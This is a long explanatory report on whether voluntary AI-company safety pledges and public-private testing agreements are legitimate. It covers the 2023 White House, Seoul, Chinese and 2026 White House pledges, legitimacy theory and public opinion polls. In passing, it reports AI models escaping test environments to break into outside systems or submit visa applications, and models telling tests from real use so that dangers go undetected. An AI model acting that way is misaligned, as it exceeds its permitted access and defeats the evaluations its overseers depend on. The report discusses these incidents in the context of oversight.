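# Public legitimacy of voluntary industry commitments and public-private partnerships on AI safety

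## What legitimacy means when an industry makes its own safety rules

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have promised governments that they will take safety precautions that no law requires. Six of them signed one such agreement at the White House in September 2026. Some companies also let government bodies test their models under voluntary agreements. Legitimacy means both the right to govern a matter and the belief that somebody has that right, so it concerns whether publics and governments should accept these arrangements and whether they do.

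People can be wrong about whether a company has the right to make its own safety rules. Suppose two developers each promise to check, before releasing any new model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. One runs the check every time and has twice held a model back. It publishes almost nothing about this, people dislike the company, and most assume the promise is for show. The other has a good reputation and a popular chief executive, but it skips the check whenever a deadline is close, and nobody outside the company has noticed. The second developer would do better in an opinion poll, but an inspector with access to both companies' records would favour the first.

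The poll measures sociological legitimacy, which Buchanan and Keohane (2006) define in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* as the widespread belief that an institution has the right to rule, including the right to issue rules and penalize violations. Perceived legitimacy is the same belief among the people an arrangement affects. An arrangement has normative legitimacy if it deserves their acceptance by some stated moral or democratic standard, whatever they believe. The inspector's report is relevant to normative legitimacy but doesn't settle it, because someone could hold that a private company has no right to decide how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable, however careful its tests are.

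Surveys can't settle whether such rules are legitimate either, because the answer depends on which standard one picks. The legal scholar Julia Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, sorts the usual standards into four groups, based on whether a regulator follows written norms and fair procedure, pursues just ends, performs well, or fits a model of democracy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies one standard to AI by asking whether an arrangement justifies its decisions in public, in terms that those subject to them could reasonably accept. Rost used this question and five others to assess six arrangements, ranging from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories. Legitimacy came under strain more consistently across the six than the ability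 to correct or halt a system did. A single analyst made all the ratings, using their own framework, so the exercise is more useful as an example of a normative test than as a verdict on voluntary commitments.

An arrangement can also be weak in both normative and sociological legitimacy. Zelli's *Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Climate Governance* found that corporate climate action had limited normative legitimacy, with initiatives often shutting out local and critical voices, and that its sociological legitimacy was fragile.

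### From promise to statute

The thing that people accept or reject can be anything from a blog post to something close to a law. By 2001 policy-makers were telling one another to think of state and non-state regulation as a continuum, as Black's earlier *Decentring Regulation* (2001) reports. For AI the line runs roughly like this, with invented examples:

| Form | What it is | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
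| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company to follow a practice that no law requires of it | A developer promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities |
| Self-regulation | Rules that an industry writes, applies and enforces on its own members | An association of developers expels a member that releases an untested model |
| Public-private partnership | A standing agreement under which a government body and companies share a safety task | A state institute tests models before release because the developers have agreed to it |
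| Co-regulation | Industry carries out part of the rule-making or enforcement, and the state sets limits or stands ready to step in | A law makes developers write a safety code and lets a minister impose one if theirs is weak |
| Statute | The legislature makes the rules and a public authority enforces them | A regulator can block a release |

The terms for industry rule-making vary a good deal. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches* lists nine names for pledges by polluting firms and notes that there are others. According to a Canadian government guide quoted in *Decentring Regulation*, there is nothing voluntary about self-regulation, because in Canada the term meant the powers that the state delegates to professions. Public-private partnerships are the hardest to place. The Australian government used the category "quasi-regulation" for rules that lack legal force but have an air of official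 authority, and it included agreements between industry and government. A testing agreement fits that category fairly well, but a partnership could also rest on a statute, which would make it closer to government regulation.

Why a scheme exists matters as much as its form. Black distinguishes voluntary self-regulation, in which government has no part, from three other kinds. In coerced self-regulation, an industry makes rules only because it faces the threat of a statute. In sanctioned self-regulation, government approves rules the industry has written, and in mandated self-regulation, government requires the industry to write them within a set framework. A pledge that companies sign at a minister's request while a bill is in draft looks voluntary but has the origins of coerced self-regulation. The pressure behind it is usually called regulatory threat, the credible prospect that government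 will legislate if voluntary action fails.

Some governments have tried to identify subjects on which industry should not make the rules. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) allowed co-regulation only where a legislative act had first set the objectives. It excluded both co-regulation and self-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". British and Australian guidance from about the same time also discouraged industry rule-making on matters of high public interest and for especially risky activities. Advanced AI seems to fail all these tests. But the Australian government also told its officials to consider self-regulation first once they had identified a problem, so the advice was less firm than it sounds.

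The label "self-regulation" affects opinion. According to *Decentring Regulation*, some people associate it with flexible rules written by those who know the business, while others associate it with a self-serving sham. When a government relies on self-regulation, observers often conclude that the government isn't serious about the issue.

### Three grounds for accepting an arrangement

Whether people accept a scheme is a separate question from why they accept it. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a review of research on organisations, identifies three grounds for acceptance.

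Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. A hospital that uses a developer's model might back the developer's voluntary testing because the testing gives the hospital early warning of faults, and because it fears a licensing law would delay the next version. Moral legitimacy rests on approval. A voter with no stake in the product may think it right to test a dangerous technology before selling it, or may think the procedure fair because independent scientists designed the tests. Cognitive legitimacy rests on people taking an arrangement for granted, which makes it the least visible of the three. An official who has only seen companies test their own models, and cannot picture who else would have the staff and computers to do it, accepts company testing without having judged it.

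According to the research that Black draws on, acceptance is least durable when it rests on self-interest, more durable when it rests on moral approval, and most durable when people take an arrangement for granted. If that holds for AI, support for voluntary schemes is fragile. They are new and people argue about them constantly, so few can yet have much cognitive legitimacy, and the hospital's support would end as soon as its interests changed.

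People can accept the same scheme for different reasons. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies timber, has moral legitimacy with consumers who care about forests and pragmatic legitimacy with suppliers who want to sell to those consumers. People can also accept an organisation in one role but not another. Black cites the argument that ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, is a proper organisation for technical coordination but not for broader policy, since few can take part in its closed decision-making. Similarly, the public might be content to let AI companies design tests but unwilling to let them decide what counts as a pass.

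Organisations can seek legitimacy by changing their conduct to meet people's expectations, but they can also try to change the expectations, or satisfy only the groups whose support they need. They can also associate themselves with a body that people already respect. A developer that signs a testing agreement with a government institute may gain some public trust from the association, whatever the tests find. This approach may also fail. ICANN copied procedures from a well-regarded engineering body and, on the account that Black cites, gained little by it. Still, organisations can sometimes gain legitimacy without changing their conduct, which is one reason why high public confidence is weak evidence that a company is keeping its promises.

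### Who takes part, how the process runs, what comes out

Political scientists use a different division, introduced by Fritz Scharpf, which sorts legitimacy by the stage of governing it comes from. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) defines input legitimacy as trust that the governing process responds to what the governed want, or "government by the people". It defines output legitimacy as trust that policies generally solve the common problems of the governed, or "government for the people". Both assume that government must serve the common good, and that rulers and special interests will use it for their own ends if nothing stops them.

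Systems theorists had mostly left the decision-making process between input and output unexamined. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, addresses it with the concept of throughput legitimacy, which depends on how effective, accountable and transparent the process is and how open it is to the groups it affects. In an AI testing agreement, input legitimacy depends on who had a say in the terms, throughput legitimacy on whether outsiders can see the results and whether anyone must answer for a skipped test, and output legitimacy on whether dangerous models stay off the market.

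Scharpf denies that input and output legitimacy can fully replace each other, although many writers have assumed that good results excuse a lack of participation. For throughput, Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argue that a good process cannot make up for bad results or for shutting people out, but a corrupt or biased process makes people doubt both the results and the participation. As Schmidt puts it, throughput is most salient when it is negative. This is an argument about the European Union and not a measured effect, but it implies that AI companies might gain little legitimacy by publishing test results properly, while concealing one failure could do serious damage to their legitimacy.

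The scheme needs some adjustment to fit voluntary commitments. Scharpf's independent agencies, such as central banks, make policy without facing voters, but a legislature sets their purposes and can take their independence away. A company's promise has no statute behind it, so input is weak from the start. Output is hard to observe, since a year without a disaster might show that the precautions worked or that the danger was small. Schmidt and Wood regard throughput as indispensable when political participation is remote and results are unclear in the short term. AI commitments therefore rely heavily on process, even though a good process earns less trust than good input or output.

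### Several audiences with incompatible demands

The public is only one of the groups whose acceptance counts. Black calls these groups legitimacy communities, and each judges a regulator by its own values and interests. An AI testing agreement has at least four: voters, officials, firms and campaigners. Suppose the government's testers find a serious flaw. The firm wants the finding kept secret until it has a fix, and will share less next time if the finding leaks. Campaigners want it published, since they can't otherwise tell whether the tests have any effect. The officials need the firm's cooperation and may prefer to raise the problem privately. Many voters might simply want someone other than the firm to decide whether to release the AI system.

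A scheme can meet some demands together, but others are directly opposed. The regulator then faces what Black calls a legitimacy dilemma, in which winning over one group means losing another. Her standard example is who sits on a decision-making board. Regulated firms tend to accept a board of industry representatives and technical experts, while civil society wants a much wider range of people. The Forest Stewardship Council tried to contain this conflict with separate voting chambers for social, environmental and economic members. ICANN kept changing its membership and procedures to satisfy one critic after another and, according to one account that Black reports, ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes.

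Bringing in a partner adds another audience to satisfy. To get help with enforcement from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, had to give up its blacklists of non-complying countries because neither institution would accept them. Sharing a task can also make it unclear who is responsible. If one body writes a standard and another enforces it, each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

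A regulator also can't always substitute one kind of accountability for another. An audit may satisfy people who care about competence but not those who wanted a vote. Black's article is theory backed by cases, and she proposes no formula for choosing among audiences. She notes that an organisation can ignore a group whose support it doesn't need, but it can't ignore every group.

Acceptance has practical effects, starting with compliance. Scharpf defines legitimacy as what gives people a reason to obey rules that go against their interests, even when they could easily avoid punishment. Rules that demand greater sacrifices need more legitimacy. Black points out that private regulators depend on legitimacy more than states do because they often have no law to fall back on. A voluntary AI scheme has to hold firms to their word when keeping it means giving up a product launch. Acceptance also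 helps organisations last by bringing them the support and resources they need to survive, a point that *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler and colleagues, 2026) treats as basic to the field. It affects politics too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) argues that public preferences increasingly shape which AI rules elected officials can credibly pursue, and that rules in line with those preferences are more likely to secure compliance and trust.

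### How a conjoint experiment works

People may approve of a testing scheme because of who writes the terms, who does the checking, or whether the results are public. An ordinary survey experiment cannot show which of these features won them over, as Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) point out in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, but a conjoint experiment can. Researchers list the features of a proposal and give each feature a few possible values. A computer then draws the values at random and shows each respondent two proposals side by side. The respondent picks one, often rates both on a scale, and usually repeats the task with new pairs.

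Lundgren and Tallberg used this design to ask 14,239 adults in seven countries about AI rules. Each proposal had either innovation or safety as its aim, either government or the technology firms in charge, and either national or international rules, giving eight possible proposals.

Because chance decides which features appear together, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose some proposals include an outside audit and others do not. The effect of the audit is

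(share of proposals with an audit that respondents chose) − (share of proposals without one that they chose).

If the shares are 56% and 44%, the audit raises a proposal's chances by 12 percentage points, averaged over everything else in the package. This is called the average marginal component effect, and estimating it takes surprisingly few people. In *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) showed 503 Americans 15 pairs each of imaginary presidential candidates, who differed in ten respects. The resulting 15,090 profiles, out of more than 200,000 possible ones, were far too few to compare particular candidates but enough to estimate each feature's average effect with reasonable precision.

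A feature can have a positive average effect even when most respondents lean against it. For example, if only one proposal in each pair has an audit, 40% of respondents always choose that proposal, and the other 60% lean slightly against audits and choose it 45% of the time, the audited proposal still wins 67% of the contests. Researchers often report results for separate groups because averages can hide this kind of split.

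The result also depends on which other features the proposals describe, because respondents guess at what is left out. If no proposal mentions penalties, some may assume that government control includes them, and the measured effect of government control will then partly reflect those assumed penalties. A design with only three features is easy for respondents to handle but more prone to this problem.

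Choices between imaginary proposals might not match choices about real ones. The evidence is limited but encouraging. Bansak and colleagues cite a comparison in which some conjoint designs closely matched actual Swiss votes on citizenship applications. Forced choices are also an imperfect measure of legitimacy, because a respondent who finds both proposals unacceptable must still pick one. The separate ratings are meant to identify such cases.

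## What AI companies have promised governments since 2023

Whether a voluntary pledge deserves acceptance depends a good deal on who signed it, what they promised, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and how the terms can change. AI companies have made five main sets of promises, the earliest in July 2023 and the latest in September 2026. The sets differ on most of these points, but none has a stated penalty for a breach.

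### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined later that year. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to UPI's *White House announces new AI actions as Apple signs on* (2024).

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies made eight promises:

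1. to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming;
2. to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to develop ways for people to tell when audio or images come from AI;
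6. to publish reports on what major new models can and can't do, including the safety tests;
7. to prioritise research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Outsiders can easily check some of these promises, such as the one to publish a report with each new model. Others are almost impossible to break. A company could keep the eighth by doing what it already planned to do, and the third covers property that every developer wants to protect anyway.

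The first promise had a more serious gap. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had agreed to test their models but had not explained how the results would affect decisions to release them. A developer could find a serious danger in a model, release it anyway and still keep the promise to test. Ee and O'Brien also found no principles for deciding when to let the public download a model's weights, a question on which the seven companies disagreed.

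The promises that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they left out products already on sale. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a new model comes out. If it means July 2023, these promises cover nearly every serious model today. If it means the day of release, they don't cover a new model that is less powerful than a rival's.

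The companies agreed to draw on independent experts for red-teaming, but they choose the experts, and no public body is responsible for checking the other seven promises. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations and said that managing the risks would require new laws.

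Congress has not passed such a law, so by their own terms the commitments still stand, though the companies may see it differently. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep to the pledges (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. These responses suggest that a pledge loses some of its force when the government that obtained it leaves office, though they don't show that any company had stopped keeping its pledges.

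### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first and a few joined later. The signatories included most of the large American developers, as well as Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France and Zhipu AI of China, which gave the pledge a much wider geographical reach than the one from 2023.

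It also went further in substance. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training and at release, and to set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or release it. This last promise gave ITPro its headline, *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. The promise closes the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found the year before, because a bad enough test result now has a consequence.

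But each company sets its own thresholds. Two developers could find the same dangerous ability in their models, and one could halt while the other went ahead, without either breaking the agreement. Companies also decide how much weight, if any, to give outside evaluators and governments when they assess risk. A company that misses its own threshold faces no penalty. Experts interviewed by ITPro argued that promises would have limited effect and renewed their calls for legislation.

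### What a safety framework contains

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which explain what dangerous capabilities each company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A few had already done so. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December.

Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company lists the capabilities that worry it, typically help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, and often some form of loss of control over the model. It describes a threshold for each one, which for biology might be the point at which a model gives a person with little training real help in making a known pathogen. The company explains when it will test for the capability and which safeguards must be in place if a model reaches the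 threshold, such as filters on dangerous questions or tighter security around the weights. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to delay the release. Many frameworks also name the executives or board members who make the decision.

These commitments have affected releases. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The report also describes how models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which increasingly weakens this method. A model that behaves differently under test could exceed a risk threshold without anyone noticing, and the company would then release it in good faith.

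Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Where no such law applies, a framework is mostly a public promise. The company usually does the testing and judges the results, and it can change the thresholds. Some companies have weakened theirs.

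### China's industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close ties to the government. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. All 17 promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research on advanced systems.

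Much of this resembles the American and Seoul promises, but the legal setting differs. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms with the government. Those rules focus on content and public opinion, so the 2024 commitments are voluntary mainly where they address the more extreme risks of advanced models. Companies largely check their own compliance, and the commitments state no penalty for breaking them. Still, a Chinese company probably takes a bigger risk by ignoring an alliance so close to its regulator than an American company does by ignoring a pledge to a president who has left office.

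### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page text at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump published the text on Truth Social, his social media site.

News outlets reported the accord under two names, which are the title and subtitle of one document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the full version, "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use it.

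Early reports list one signatory as xAI, the company Musk founded, but the White House's list from December has SpaceX, his rocket company. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). The merger matters for the accord because one of its promises concerns the board of directors, which is now presumably SpaceX's.

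All of the six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first seven signatories in 2023, but neither signed this accord, although Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting. The accord has fewer members than the 2023 or Seoul pledges, and no foreign ones. According to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before.

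The signatories promised four "layers of controls and audits", and ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of them in full. In the first, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into systems. Recent incidents prompted the requirement on hacking. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

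The other three layers check the first. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a company's monitoring software misses a model copying files out of its test environment. The internal team should catch the failure. If it doesn't, the auditor still might, and the board committee should then make managers fix the software. Large companies have long checked their accounts in a similar way, with a finance department, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But the law sets the standards for accounts, determines who may audit them and requires listed companies to publish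 the auditor's opinion, and the accord has no equivalent of these rules.

The accord is the most specific of the pledges about who inside a company is responsible for safety. However, its four layers do not require companies to publish audits, although the 2023 signatories had agreed to publish their safety tests. The companies also did not repeat the Seoul promise to halt. They agreed to fix the problems they find, but did not say whether a model must stay off the market until then.

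The accord's signatories wrote that its four layers would give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. Keeping the audits private would fit poorly with that purpose, because the public would have to base its confidence on the existence of an auditor. This is roughly what Suchman meant by gaining legitimacy through association with a respected body.

### What follows a breach of the accord

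The accord's text provides no further step if a board committee ignores its auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Amodei said the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. When Trump talked about catching those who use AI for harm, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA.

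He left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which some observers consider the most plausible enforcer. The FTC can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promises an audit and never commissions one may have done so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gives this as one reason for its generally favourable view of the accord. It argues that the FTC's ability to act on broken public promises gives a self-regulatory scheme real enforcement, and that letting companies choose an auditor without a government licence avoids the usual faults of licensing. Audit records could also help courts decide whether a developer was reckless or unlucky.

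The FTC argument works well for promises that are matters of fact, such as hiring an auditor, but poorly for promises of "robust" controls. Whether controls are robust is a matter of opinion, and a company with weak ones could defend the word in court for years. The first layer, on which the other three depend, is therefore the hardest to enforce this way.

Cato lists many gaps in the accord. Nobody has said who decides whether controls are robust, or whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action. The penalties could be fines, or something close to a ban if the government used export controls, as Cato says it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It's unclear whether the government could impose sanctions while an FTC case was pending. The accord states the companies' duties but no duties or limits for the government. Cato concludes that the executive branch has wide room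 to punish a developer with little justification, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning.

People usually worry that a voluntary pledge is too weak. Cato argues that vague consequences can also make it too strong, because a company that can't tell what counts as a breach may do whatever officials want. The same accord could have both problems, since an administration could overlook serious failures by a company it likes and punish trivial ones by a company it doesn't, without contradicting its terms.

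The accord also doesn't bind companies that haven't signed, so a new developer could ignore it. Courts might come to treat the four layers as the industry's standard of care, so that a company without them would look negligent, but Cato expects that to take time. If they did, smaller companies would have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

Other critics objected to the voluntary approach itself. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before.

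### How the accord can change, and the December deadlines

The accord has no procedure for amendments. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they can fill in the details themselves. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". The companies also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which is much weaker than the White House's 2023 statement that new laws would be necessary. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation while Congress is deadlocked.

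The government has begun to add to the accord's terms through officials' statements. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on October 15, 2026 and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord. That week, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. This was a new demand, because none of the accord's four layers requires companies to notify the government. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

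On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

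*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does in one respect, since before December a company could say indefinitely that it was working on an audit, and from January anyone can ask for the auditor's name. But the deadlines cover only setup. The White House statement gave no date for a first audit report and no consequence for missing a deadline, and companies promised only to aim for a board committee. The order is also odd, since the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. An auditor might use that month to help improve the standards, or might end up checking a company against the company's own rules.

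### The pledges compared

| Pledge | Who signed | What they promised | Who checks | What follows a breach | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Eight promises, including red-teaming and public reports | The companies, with experts they choose | No stated penalty | Meant to last until regulation covers the same issues |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, from several countries | Risk thresholds, and a halt if safeguards fall short | The companies, with outside evaluators as they see fit | No stated penalty | Each company sets and revises its own thresholds |
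| Safety frameworks, since 2023 | Individual companies; 12 published or updated one in 2025 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards to match | Usually the company itself | No stated penalty, except where law now covers part of the framework | The company rewrites it |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies | Safety teams, red-teaming, data protection, more openness | Largely the companies | No stated penalty | No known procedure |
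| September 2026 accord | Six companies and Trump | Internal controls, a checking team, an external auditor, a board committee | The team, the auditor and the committee; a government working group oversees the accord | "Morally binding", with no stated penalty | Companies meet to set standards; possible legislation later |

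## Who the public wants to oversee AI

The September 2026 accord lets AI companies write their own safety controls and choose the auditors who check them. People in the United States, Britain and Germany generally seem to want government to have a larger role, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. In 2026 one pollster found that 86% of Americans wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards, while another found that only 23% would pick a federal agency to monitor AI safety. No known poll has asked directly about the accord, so the best available evidence concerns similar arrangements.

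### Governments against firms in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment gives the clearest international comparison. The survey company Dynata ran it online in December 2025, with at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a short summary of AI's benefits and risks in that field.

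The aim of the rules mattered most. Proposals to protect people's safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals to promote innovation. Proposals from government authorities were only roughly 3 points more likely to win than proposals from technology firms.

These figures understate both preferences. In about 43% of the pairs the two proposals had the same author, and a choice between two government proposals reveals nothing about how people compare governments with firms. The gap in direct contests is

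(gap over all pairs) ÷ (share of pairs in which the two proposals differ).

For government against firms, this gives 3 ÷ 0.57, or about 5 points, so government won roughly 53% of the direct contests. By the same calculation, safety won about 60% against innovation. Respondents therefore leaned towards government without really rejecting the firms. Their separate ratings fit this interpretation, since even the less popular options, including rules from technology firms, scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

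The aim of a rule mattered so much more to respondents than who wrote it that they preferred safety rules from firms to innovation rules from governments. This is somewhat encouraging for companies that make safety promises, but the proposals described firms as "developing" a regulation and didn't mention who would enforce it or whether a firm could ignore it. Some respondents may have liked having engineers draft rules that the state would then enforce. The accord has no stated penalties, so relying on it would take more public trust than relying on rules the state enforces.

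### Where the preference for government disappears

Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured government oversight, most strongly in China. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans showed no significant preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority where the state is less well equipped to govern a complex technology, which they think may explain the results in Brazil and South Africa.

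The Indian result is less reliable than it appears. Few Indians with little education took part, so the analysis gave some of them up to 17 times the average weight to make the sample match the population. Without this weighting, Indians also significantly prefer government. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions.

The preference also disappeared for AI in the workplace. Across the seven countries, respondents had no clear view on whether governments or firms should write the rules for this use, although they favoured government for policing and warfare. This isn't very surprising, since firms already run most workplaces. It is less clear which result applies to testing frontier models. The models are commercial products, like most workplace software, but the tests check for dangers such as biological weapons,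 which people usually expect the state to handle.

In the British and German samples, respondents averaged 5.5 and 5.3 out of 7 when asked whether AI needs regulation, compared with 5.4 for Americans. The preference for safety over innovation was larger in Britain and Germany than in the other countries surveyed, and respondents in both favoured government over firms and international over national rules. British, German and American respondents preferred safety rules regardless of who wrote them. Chinese respondents gave more weight to who wrote the rules, and preferred proposals from their national government whether the aim was safety or innovation.

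People can want government to oversee AI without expecting it to do the job well. In a KPMG study reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), only 45% of people in the United Kingdom had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 70% in India. Yet it was the British who clearly preferred government in the experiment nearly three years later. Respondents in the experiment who had more confidence in their government did favour it more strongly. But in Britain at least, some support for government may come from people who like the alternative less.

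### What Americans said around the time of the accord

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 American adults from September 24 to 27, 2026, finishing two days before the accord. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish AI guardrails, and 81% put safety ahead of innovation. An Arabic-language report, Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, states that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

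The 86% majority supports making standards compulsory, which the accord does not do. It doesn't necessarily support government oversight, because "independent" doesn't specify who would write the standards. A federal agency would qualify, but a private standards body might too.

A poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found similarly broad agreement. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (October 8, 2026). This question doesn't specify a method either, so a supporter of the accord could agree and argue that the government is doing this through the accord.

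Two polls began after the signing. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 57% said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation (Reuters, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

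So the accord had not satisfied most people within two weeks. These polls can't show whether it changed anyone's mind, because they don't compare answers from just before and just after the signing. Some respondents had presumably never heard of it.

### Voluntary or required

The closest thing to a vote on voluntary arrangements is a survey reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). On June 10 and 11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, showed 1,007 likely voters several pairs of policies for the most advanced AI and asked which policy in each pair they preferred. Those who chose neither were unsure.

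| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must build in safeguards against extreme risks | No regulation of developers | 78% | 8% |
| Formal safety review before release | Government relies mostly on companies' own tests | 68% | 20% |
| Companies must submit models for government review | Companies may submit models if they choose | 65% | 22% |
| Government sets standards and checks compliance | Companies set standards and check themselves | 62% | 24% |
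| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation of developers | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Developers must build in safeguards against extreme risks | 21% | 66% |

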